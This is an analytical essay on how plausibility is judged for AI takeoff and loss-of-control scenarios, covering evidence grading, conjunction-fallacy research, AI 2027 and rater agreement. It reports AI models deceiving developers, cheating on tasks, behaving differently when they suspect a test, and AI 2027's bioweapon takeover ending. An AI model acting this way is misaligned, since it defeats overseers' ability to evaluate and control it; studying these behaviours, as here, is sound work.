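A single "insufficient" mark gets a study labelled speculative, whatever it found. This is reasonable for construct validity, because a test that measures the wrong thing provides no evidence about what it was meant to measure. It is too strict for the other two kinds of validity. One well-documented case of a model deceiving its developers would show that models can deceive, even if the setting was unusual and the study covered only one type of deception. Uuk and colleagues concede that a study with a positive finding in a somewhat artificial setting can get the same label as one that found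 nothing.

A grade of "speculative" can also mean either that usable studies conflict or that there are none. For autonomous replication, two usable studies reached opposite conclusions, but the property would have received the same grade if neither had been usable. Yager's rule in Dempster–Shafer theory similarly treats conflict as ignorance. Policymakers would want to know which applies, because it determines whether they need to find out why decent tests disagree or build the decent tests that are lacking.

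The number of studies has little effect on a property's grade. Ten independent studies, each weakly plausible, would leave a property weakly plausible, while a single strong study could make it highly plausible. Goal misgeneralisation has the same grade as strategic deception, though it has only one study and strategic deception has seven. That one study arguably deserved a lower mark, because Uuk and colleagues call the property "poorly defined" and suspect that the behaviour may have been random or inconsistent. Under their marking guide, a poorly defined property is grounds for "insufficient", which would have given goal misgeneralisation a grade of speculative.

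They stress that external validity is the most widespread weakness, and no study received "reasonable" for it. They suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve it for the most dangerous properties, since nobody should release an AI system to see whether it spreads. But the rule requires only two "reasonable" marks out of three, so a study can make a property "highly plausible" without good evidence that the result would hold outside the laboratory. The one study with a "highly implausible" label received it because its other two marks were "reasonable".

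The method has no formula for combining the eight properties, because nobody has a validated model of how they interact. Uuk and colleagues nevertheless summarise loss of control as "weakly plausible", the strongest grade that any property reached. If the scenario needs all eight properties, the strongest grade is the wrong one to use. In all the formal systems that Friedman and Halpern cover, a story can be no more plausible than its least plausible part, which here is situational awareness, graded weakly implausible. One possible defence is that some of the properties are helpful but not necessary. Uuk and colleagues call them "necessary contributors", but they justify including persuasion mostly by saying that it is a generally useful skill, and an AI system might escape control without persuading anyone.

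The same problem exists between individual properties. According to Uuk and colleagues, a model needs situational awareness to fake good behaviour or hide its abilities during a test, because it has to recognise the test. Yet strategic deception has a higher grade than situational awareness. This is acceptable if the grades only describe how good the evidence is, but it makes them unsuitable for ranking the properties by how likely AI systems are to have them. The grades also depend on how strict the raters are.

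### Situational awareness after mid-2025

The studies tested systems available up to mid-2025, and the "weakly implausible" grade for situational awareness was doubtful even for those. Two weakly plausible studies and two weakly implausible ones are a tie, which on a literal reading makes the property speculative. Uuk and colleagues broke the tie with the highly implausible study, the strongest in their collection. They counted another study against the property partly because its scores rose with general ability, so the test may not have measured situational awareness specifically. This is a reason to doubt the test, but it doesn't show that the models lacked the property.

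More recent results point the other way. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This doesn't strictly contradict the grade, even apart from the difference in models. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100% without being able to tell tests from real use. To rule this out, researchers also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real use. The grading rule also might not count the new figure. All three raters gave a construct validity rating of "insufficient" to a 2025 study of whether models recognise tests, and a similar rating for the AISI result would leave the overall grade unchanged.

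Evidence that awareness of being tested changes what a model does is more informative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined its models' internal states as well as their answers. A judge model connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

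*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which a line added to a task told the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and the model didn't have to notice the test by itself. But Fable 5.2 did act on information about its situation, which is part of what situational awareness means. Together, these results make "weakly implausible" a poor grade for situational awareness in the models of late 2026.

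This also shows why findings for and against an ability shouldn't be treated as equivalent. If a test shows that a model can do something, later models will usually be able to do it too, but a finding that a model can't do something may be out of date within months. Uuk and colleagues wanted to assess claims about near-future AI, so they should have reduced the weight of negative results faster than that of positive ones.

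Better situational awareness can also lower the other grades. Under the marking guide, a result is "insufficient" for external validity if it probably arose because models recognised the test. As models get better at recognising tests, more studies of deception or self-preservation could become speculative. The evidence for loss of control would then look weaker just as AI systems acquired one of the properties that loss of control may require.

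Researchers can measure part of external validity without relying on raters. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, which made them look less safe, whereas Uuk and colleagues had suggested that artificial tests may understate the risk. Telling a model only that it was under evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. That may help explain the result with Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark.

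### Could the method grade a fast takeoff?

Researchers would first have to break a fast takeoff into links they can examine separately. AI systems must be able to do AI research, their work must speed up progress, and the speed-up must continue despite limits such as the supply of chips or the difficulty of finding new ideas. Only the first link can be tested on an AI system in the way Uuk and colleagues require.

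In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. In a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described that model as well below the company's human researchers. In its November report on Mythos 5.2, METR found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought this unlikely.

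Under the rule, this evidence would probably give full automation of AI research a grade of weakly implausible or speculative. That grade would have little bearing on the plausibility of a fast takeoff, which depends on what later models can do and could begin before automation is complete. Much of the evidence is also hard to mark. METR based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on known trends and on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran only a few tests of its own. The marking guide has no criteria for an interview with a company employee.

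Trends are more relevant to takeoff than the abilities of any one model, but they depend on the choice of tasks. METR estimates how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. When it revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, the older figure implies roughly tenfold growth and the newer one roughly seventeenfold. This is a problem of content validity, and a label such as "weakly plausible" would hide how much the choice of tasks affects the estimate.

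The best evidence about the effect on progress comes from inside AI companies. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but this estimate covers only one company and isn't a test result. Chip supply and the difficulty of finding new ideas aren't properties of an AI system, so grading the evidence on them would require different questions, such as whether past growth is a good guide to growth during a takeoff.

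Even if every link had a grade, researchers would have to decide how to combine the grades, and the weakest link would be a better starting point than the strongest. The combined grade would still describe whether the feedback loop can work, not how fast it would run. A takeoff of three months and one of three years could have the same grades, because both need AI that can do AI research. To tell them apart, researchers would have to estimate how large the speed-up would be and how long it could last.

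## What makes a scenario believable to its readers?

Uuk and colleagues graded published tests of AI systems, but most people who call an AI scenario plausible have only read a story and found it convincing. Psychologists have studied what makes a story convincing, and some of their findings are a problem for scenario writers, because the details that persuade readers often make a story less likely to come true.

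### Floods, earthquakes and an invasion of Poland

In April 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students about events that might happen in 1983. Half judged the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, by the conjunction rule, but the students gave it a higher probability.

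That July, Tversky and Kahneman repeated the test with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They made the same mistake:

| Judges | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Flood that drowns over 1,000: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
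| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating the average. Tversky and Kahneman think people first consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and that high likelihood raises the estimate for the two events together. They suggest the increase was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway.

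A detail can make a scenario seem more probable when it is connected to the outcome. In one experiment, 58% of students mistakenly thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. Only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above drug addiction, but 50% of a second group did so when the statement added that he wanted to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to help most when it is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not the first thing that comes to mind.

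Takeoff scenarios contain many such motives. On this evidence, many readers would find "A company that fears a Chinese rival cuts short its safety tests and loses control of its most advanced AI" more believable than "A company loses control of its most advanced AI", because the longer version explains why it happened. Participants in the experiments judged the probability of single sentences, so the results don't show how large the effect would be for a long AI scenario.

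### Mistake or reminder?

The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who judged only a break in relations may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If so, 0.14% was the poor estimate, and the longer version reminded people of something they should have considered. A scenario can also alert readers to a possibility they had missed. Someone who learns of a new route to a fast takeoff has good reason to find fast takeoff more plausible than before, but not to find that route more plausible than fast takeoff in general.

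Students saw both statements together in the heart attack question, so forgetfulness doesn't explain their answers. Some may have taken "has had a heart attack" to mean "has had a heart attack and is not over 55". Tversky and Kahneman accepted that such misunderstandings happen. They reserved the word "fallacy" for errors that most people would admit were conceptual after an explanation, and reported that their respondents' later comments fitted that description.

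Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that probability theory need not apply to single events, and that far fewer people commit the conjunction fallacy when researchers ask how many people out of 100 fit each description. This seriously limits the original finding, but it does little to help scenario writers, because a takeoff is a single event and there is no group of 100 takeoffs to count. A survey could ask respondents to imagine 100 possible futures, but they would have to invent the futures they counted.

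Explaining the rule helps more in some settings than in others. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students a correct and an incorrect argument about a bet on dice, 76% picked the correct one. A similar argument worked much less well for their best-known problem, in which people read a sketch of a woman named Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A story about AI companies and governments is more like the Linda problem than the dice bet, so a reminder of the rule at the top of a survey may not help much.

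### Fit with what readers already know

Connell and Keane (2006) argue in *A Model of Plausibility* that people find a scenario plausible if it fits their prior knowledge. For example, "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" is plausible because readers know that sharp objects burst balloons. They would find "The balloon landed on the pin and melted" less plausible, since they have to suppose that the pin was extremely hot.

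In their theory, plausibility rises when several separate pieces of knowledge support the link between events. It falls when the link needs a long explanation or when the reader has to assume something the story never mentions. A complicated story can still be plausible if it has strong support, but an unsupported assumption makes even a simple story less plausible.

Connell and Keane built a computer model of this process. It takes two sentences, searches a store of general knowledge for ways to connect them, and rates their plausibility from 0 to 10. For example, if a pack of hounds sees a fox and then growls, the model finds that dogs are predators and foxes are prey, so the dogs may be hunting. It also finds weaker explanations, such as the dogs growling at another animal, and marks these as conjecture. Its scores closely matched people's ratings.

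In earlier experiments, Connell and Keane (2004) found that people rated pairs of sentences as most plausible when one event caused the other. Ratings were lower when the second sentence described something in the first, lower still when one event merely came after the other, and lowest when the sentences were unrelated. Rewording the sentences without changing the events had no reliable effect. Connell (2004), in *Making the Implausible Plausible*, showed that people rate a normally implausible scenario as more plausible if something prompts them to connect its events. Scenario writers prompt readers to make these connections whenever they add "because" or "as a result".

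This theory fits the conjunction experiments if plausibility depends on how much work a detail leaves to the reader. Otherwise the two seem to conflict, because added detail makes a story more complex and should therefore make it less plausible. An earthquake explains a flood, so the reader doesn't have to come up with a cause. A detail that needs its own explanation, such as a sudden alliance between two rival AI companies, adds to the reader's work.

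There is no past takeoff to compare a scenario with, so readers have to compare it with other things they know. Someone who thinks of the nuclear arms race will probably find a race between governments easy to believe, while someone who thinks of earlier AI hype may find a stall easier to believe, as some members of GO-Science's public panel did. Judging scenarios by their fit with past experience pushes readers towards the "comfortable, seemingly probable futures" that Sarma and colleagues warn planners not to anchor on.

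Connell and Keane's model handles only two sentences. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) considered longer stories, analysing 23 cases in which people tried to make sense of complex situations. In their account, people build a narrative as a string of states and judge how plausible each transition is. This is a sensible way to look for a weak link, but a reader who finds every transition plausible may well conclude that the whole story is about as plausible as a typical transition, which greatly overrates a long story.

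### Who wrote it, and how it looks

Readers also judge things outside the story. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, combined work from philosophy, psychology, linguistics and the study of narrative into a model of how people who had no part in writing an energy scenario assess it. The model connects perceived plausibility to four things:

- how the scenario tells its story and how its parts fit together
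- how credible the reader finds its sources and methods
- the reader's view of the world
- the reader's style of thinking.

In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020), Schmidt-Scheele also describes an experiment that tested some of these ideas and produced both quantitative and qualitative results. She adds that assessments vary with the method used to build a scenario. Readers could therefore rate the same AI future differently depending on whether it is described in a table of compatible factors or a short story.

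Schmidt-Scheele calls plausibility necessary but not sufficient for a scenario to be used. In *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, Braunreiter (2023) found that executives at Swiss energy utilities often relied on a small set of the many published scenarios, partly because they knew the organisation that had published them and were used to its style of reporting. If officials choose AI scenarios in the same way, they may not read a careful scenario from an unknown group, however plausible it is.

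Few readers can check a model of the energy system or a forecast of AI research themselves, so trusting a familiar source is not irrational. But readers apply the source's reputation to the whole document. A group may know a lot about training AI systems and very little about how the Chinese government makes decisions, yet a single rating of its scenario covers both.

Energy scenarios are also an imperfect guide to AI ones. Their readers know the industry and can compare a scenario with decades of figures on prices and demand. Readers of AI scenarios have less to compare them with, so they may depend even more on the author's reputation and their own worldview, though neither study tested this.

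A story may not be the best way to reach sceptics. Wimmer (2026) studied which texts people choose to read and concluded that plain exposition may work better than narrative for content that challenges readers' beliefs. The study doesn't address how plausible people find a text once they have read it. But if people who doubt that AI will advance quickly avoid dramatic stories about it, an author will get plausibility ratings mostly from readers who were already sympathetic.

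### How one scenario changes a recommendation

Scenarios can also change what experts recommend. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments at American transport agencies, with participants who included company executives and government planners. In the first two, the experts said whether the agency should make each of 15 or 16 investments, such as highways and ports, with the next 30 years in mind, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario. The experts read it, watched a video about it, discussed it in a group and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. They then answered the original questions again.

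Those questions were still about the next 30 years in general, not about the scenario, yet at an ocean port, 71% of the experts' judgements changed. Changed judgements became more favourable 63% of the time when they concerned an investment that the group had found useful in its scenario, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. They became less favourable 69% of the time when the group had found the investment wasteful, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had started out certain changed only 37% of their judgements.

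Some of this shift may have been reasonable, because an expert can learn from a scenario that a rail line has a use nobody had mentioned. But the experts received their scenarios at random, which is no reason to think one future is more likely than another.

The evidence has two weaknesses. No control group discussed the investments without a scenario, so some judgements might have changed anyway. The same experts also supplied both the votes on usefulness and the later recommendations, so anyone who came to favour an investment during the discussion would probably support it in both. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain.

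The experts then saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. Afterwards, their average confidence at the port was almost the same as at the start, 81%, although 69% of the judgements had changed. In the third experiment, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and several more flexible ways to invest. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after they had worked with several scenarios. Officials planning for AI might likewise prefer policies they can adjust if they read about both a slow and a fast takeoff. If they read about only one, these results suggest that some will lean towards policies that suit it.

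### Asking people to be surprised

If readers judge plausibility by what they already know, a scenario project that asks for plausible extremes will get rather tame ones. Derbyshire and colleagues tested a simple remedy, asking for surprising values instead. Their experiment covered British house prices as well as coronavirus deaths. The 264 participants, all with degrees or equivalent qualifications, looked at diagrams of what drives prices. The researchers told them that the median price was £264,244 and asked for a high and a low value for a year later.

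For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for people asked for "probable" values, £91,000 for "plausible" ones and £193,000 for "surprising" ones. Asking for "plausible" rather than "probable" values widened the gap slightly, though the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. Asking for "surprising" values widened it far more. For coronavirus deaths, the averages under "surprising" were also much higher, but a few enormous answers seem to account for much of that, so the house price result is more convincing.

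Half the diagrams on each topic had more causes and more links between them. The researchers expected people who saw these diagrams to give wider ranges, because each extra cause is another way for the outcome to vary, but they found no significant effect.

A questionnaire at the end complicates the researchers' conclusion that people understand "probable" and "plausible" similarly. Participants rated how well 11 statements fitted the word they had worked with. In the "plausible" group, ratings for "likely to happen" and "there is strong evidence that it will happen" tended to go together, while ratings for a compelling story, coherent causes and a lack of obstacles formed a separate cluster. The "probable" group's ratings also separated likelihood from the quality of the story. So people can apparently distinguish a good story from a likely event, even if they don't reliably do so when asked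 what is "plausible". A survey about AI scenarios could therefore ask separately whether the events follow from one another and whether they are likely to happen.

The experiment measured how extreme the answers were, not how accurate, so it doesn't show that wider ranges are better. The participants also worked alone online for about 20 minutes, while real scenario planners spend days together.

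### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario of recent years, relies heavily on detail. Published in April 2025, it describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, the United States races China and everyone dies; in the other, developers slow down and things go better. The team used about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging.

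AI 2027 gives several reasons for its detail. Claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so it aims to be concrete and quantitative, even though this means showing only one of many possible futures. Writing out the whole picture also helped its writers notice questions and connections they had missed. Concrete predictions also let people check years later who was right. Because the stated goal is predictive accuracy, the writers can't answer a critic by saying that the scenario was only meant to provoke thought.

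In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was the year they considered most likely for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The two differ because AGI could arrive much later than expected but only a little sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and less to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 28%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029. A story needs a single date, and readers remember the one in the title.

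Max Harms makes a related point in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. Harms largely shares the scenario's outlook but calls it "unrealistically smooth". Real history includes wars, terrorist attacks and scandals, and such events can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. Harms therefore thinks the most likely single story has humans losing control at the end of 2027, while the median is around 2030 or 2031. Adding a few strange events would make the scenario more like real history but less probable, because each particular event is unlikely.

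Connell and Keane's theory implies that an unexpected war would also make the story less believable, because readers would have to explain it. Scenario writers therefore have a reason to leave out the kind of event that most often causes delays. If they do, the scenarios readers find most believable will tend to have dates that are too early.

### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and a reader thinks each is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The reader can therefore find every step believable even though the scenario as a whole is unlikely.

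| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability from scenarios rate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, as more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan's failure. A ten-step plan, for example, can be more likely to fail than succeed even when each step is likely to work.

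This arithmetic is easy to misuse against a scenario. The 80% must be the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. A reader might give AI only a 30% chance of automating most AI research by some date, but a 90% chance if it has already automated most programming. Someone who multiplies the 30% by the chance of automated programming counts much of the same doubt twice. The result also depends on how many steps a critic divides the story into. Splitting one step into three leaves the total unchanged only if the three new chances multiply to the old one, so readers who give every step 80% will get a lower total when they add steps.

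More importantly, the 11% is the probability of that exact story, and its ending may be more likely. If a fast takeoff can happen in several ways, a reader can consistently give one detailed version 11% and fast takeoff itself 40%. The low figure is a good reason not to plan for that story alone, but it doesn't justify dismissing fast takeoff.

### Detail gives critics something to attack

In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, an AI kills almost everyone by releasing a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to this step in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the scenario assumes technology far beyond today's, which would also give people powerful tools for defence, so the attack is much less certain to succeed than the story makes it seem.

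This is the problem Nordmann called plausibility squared. A reader who imagines the attack hitting today's hospitals will find it easy to believe, but the attack takes place in a different world. If Buterin is right, changing the weapon wouldn't be enough to fix the ending, because better defences might stop other attacks too. But his objection doesn't apply to the earlier steps, so someone who accepts it could still expect superhuman AI by 2027.

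If Kokotajlo and colleagues had written only that AI might become dangerous after a race, they would have avoided this criticism, because Buterin would have had no attack to examine. The detail that misleads other readers can therefore help those who study a story step by step.

Detail can also prompt others to publish rival predictions. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt thought the scenario was far off and published an alternative list, because he thought being right wouldn't count otherwise. The list predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not have fully automated AI research, that people will still use "superintelligence" for something in the future, and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The last prediction already looks doubtful, given METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. But "meaningfully" leaves room for argument, the kind of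 vagueness Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to avoid.

AI 2027 supports its use of detail by citing a less thorough scenario that co-author Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. That scenario predicted AI systems that reason step by step, broad controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. A vague story could not have earned credit for these predictions. AI 2027 acknowledges that the earlier scenario also got many things wrong, and a fair assessment would have to count those errors too.

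Kokotajlo and colleagues also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which protects readers from being swayed by a single story better than a note about probabilities does. Their own second ending helps less because it starts from roughly the same premises as the first, so someone who reads both sees two outcomes of a fast takeoff but none of a slow one.

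## Do judges of plausibility agree with one another?

Two careful people can score the same AI scenario differently because they know different things or trust different authors. A published average doesn't show how much they disagree. An average of 3 out of 5 for a fast takeoff could come from ten judges who all gave it a 3, or from five who gave it a 1 and five who gave it a 5. Statisticians have several measures of agreement, and the right one depends on whether the judges gave ranks, labels or scores.

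### Ranks, labels and scores

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that all the judges put the items in the same order. Suppose three judges rank four takeoff scenarios from most to least plausible:

| Length of takeoff | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decade | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Three years | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| One year | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
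| One week | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If the judges did not agree at all, the totals would all be close to their average of 7.5. The actual totals differ from it by −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and the squares of these differences add up to 35. With perfect agreement, the totals would be 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the squared differences would add up to 45. W is 35 divided by 45, or 0.78.

With only three judges and four scenarios, even a Kendall's W of 0.78 is fairly weak evidence that the judges share a view. Three judges who ranked the scenarios at random would get a W of 0.33 on average, and they would reach 0.78 or more about 5% of the time.

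Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of how well judges agree when they apply labels such as "plausible" and "implausible". It equals 1 minus the ratio of the judges' disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the scenarios. One version is unaffected when some judges give consistently higher scores than others. A stricter version, called absolute agreement, counts that as disagreement.

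### Same order, different verdicts

Suppose the same three judges also score the scenarios out of 10, and the project keeps every scenario that gets at least a 5:

| Length of takeoff | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decade | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Three years | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| One year | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| One week | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Each judge ranks the scenarios in the same order as before, so W is still 0.78. But judge 1 would keep all four scenarios, judge 2 would keep two and judge 3 would keep none. For each scenario, two of the three pairs of judges disagree about whether it passes. The disagreement rate is therefore 67%, compared with 55% expected by chance, so alpha is −0.22.

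The intraclass correlation is 0.59 excluding differences in how generously the judges score overall, and only 0.20 including them. These differences account for two thirds of the variation in the scores and have nothing to do with takeoff.

Someone who only wants to know which scenario has the most support can rely on the judges' ranking. But the projects by GO-Science, the Centre for Future Generations and the OECD used plausibility as a threshold that scenarios had to meet, so they needed their judges to agree on where it lies. None published the individual judgements that would show whether the judges agreed.

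### Three raters and 75 marks

Uuk and colleagues published their individual judgements. Three of them marked 25 pairs of study and property on three kinds of validity, for a total of 75 items. All three gave the same mark on 45 items, two agreed on 29, and all three differed on one.

For these marks, they report a Fleiss' kappa (a close relative of alpha) of 0.24, which they call fair, and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.67, which they call substantial. Both coefficients adjust the same raw agreement, 73% between pairs of raters, but they differ widely because they define chance agreement differently. Since 79% of all marks were "proceed with caution", raters marking at random in the same proportions would match 64% of the time, and Fleiss' method uses that figure as chance agreement. Gwet's method gives only 18%.

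Uuk and colleagues argue that kappa is misleadingly low when one mark is so common. This is a recognised problem with kappa, but AC1 makes the raters' agreement look better than it was on the most consequential mark. The raters were unanimous on 45 items, and they marked 43 of those "caution". The most consequential mark is "insufficient", because a single one that survives the vote makes a study speculative. At least one of the three raters chose "insufficient" on 19 items, and on 15 of those only one did.

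The raters may also have agreed more than outsiders would, because they were co-authors who used the same marking guide and had access to the same AI-written lists of possible flaws. Uuk and colleagues say that the raters scored independently but that no strict protocol kept these lists separate from the scoring.

Voting separately on each kind of validity can also produce a label that most of the raters' own marks don't support. Only one study, a test of situational awareness, was labelled "highly implausible", and to get that label it needed to be judged "reasonable" for both construct and content validity. One rater marked it "reasonable" for construct validity only, another for content validity only, and the third for both. "Reasonable" therefore won a majority for each kind of validity, though only one rater's own marks supported the label. The label matters because Uuk and colleagues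 relied on that study to break a tie.

The vote made two other studies, one on reward hacking and one on persuasion, look stronger than most raters thought they were. For each study, two of the three raters gave an "insufficient" mark, but for different kinds of validity, so each rater was outvoted. Both studies were rated weakly plausible.

The vote hides much of the disagreement between raters. When the grading rule is applied to each rater's marks separately, all three raters' labels match on only nine of the 25 pairs. The grades for whole properties are much more consistent, and six of the eight would be the same whichever rater's marks were used. Persuasion would drop to speculative under one rater. Situational awareness would be close to a tie under two, with three usable studies against two for one rater and two against one for the other. The grades are stable mainly because one usable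 study is often enough to make a property weakly plausible, so raters can disagree about most of the evidence and still reach the same grade.

### Imagined strict and lenient raters

Uuk and colleagues also considered how the grades would change under a stricter or a more lenient rater:

| Property | Published | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
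| Agency | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

The strict rater changes six grades and the lenient rater changes four. Situational awareness is the only property that changes direction, and Uuk and colleagues recommend it as the top priority for better tests.

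These raters are hypothetical. Two of the authors, with help from an AI system, decided how far the grades could move, and some of the results don't seem to follow from their own rule. A lenient rater gives studies higher marks, so the studies that found against a property would count at least as much as before. Strategic deception has one usable study against it, and under the rule any such study prevents a grade of "highly plausible". Situational awareness would still have its "highly implausible" study, so lenient marking could make it speculative at most, not weakly plausible.

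The strict result for situational awareness is possible but odd. To produce it, a rater would have to reject both usable studies that found the property, yet give the strongest study against it two marks of "reasonable". Only one of the three real raters gave that study both marks. The table shows that the grades depend on the rater, but the three real raters' marks are better evidence of how much.

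### Do experts agree because they know more?

The 2022 survey by Kilian and colleagues is the closest thing to plausibility scores for timelines and takeoff, but they report no agreement coefficient. They found that respondents who said they had basic knowledge scored the conditions "somewhat haphazardly", with wide variation, while those who reported intermediate or expert knowledge stayed closer to the average. Kilian and colleagues suggest that newcomers are drawn to extreme scores and that people with more experience tend to judge more moderately.

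The experts could have produced a narrow spread by ticking "even chance" in nearly every row, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they agreed about anything interesting. Kilian and colleagues also describe the newcomers' answers as varying strongly "across questions", which could partly mean that the newcomers gave different scores to different conditions, as judges are supposed to do. An intraclass correlation for each group would show how well its members agreed, because it compares the differences between judges with the differences between conditions.

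Even if the experts did agree, their agreement may have come from shared opinions rather than knowledge. Kilian and colleagues defined an expert as someone knowledgeable who actively works on AI alignment or risk. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose such work, and those who do choose it tend to read the same authors. The researchers also recruited through alignment forums and conferences on existential risk, where people are likely to share an outlook.

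*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to learn them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could, by teaching the arguments to a random half of the respondents and then surveying everyone again.

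Background also affects the answers of people who are all experts by the usual standards. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. This difference is hard to explain by what each group knew about AI.

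Agreement among judges does not guarantee accuracy. Todd found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated recent progress, so a panel drawn from both could have agreed closely and still been wrong.

### Probabilities vary just as widely

Disagreement would be a strong argument against plausibility scores if experts agreed on probabilities, but they don't. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey that asked them to suppose AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. This meant human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They gave probabilities for five explanations and for "other scenarios". The five were:

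- a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world
- several AI systems that seek influence and eventually fail catastrophically
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about
- a war made worse by AI
- deliberate misuse.

The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other scenarios", but hardly any respondents found the five about equally likely. 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three that little. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

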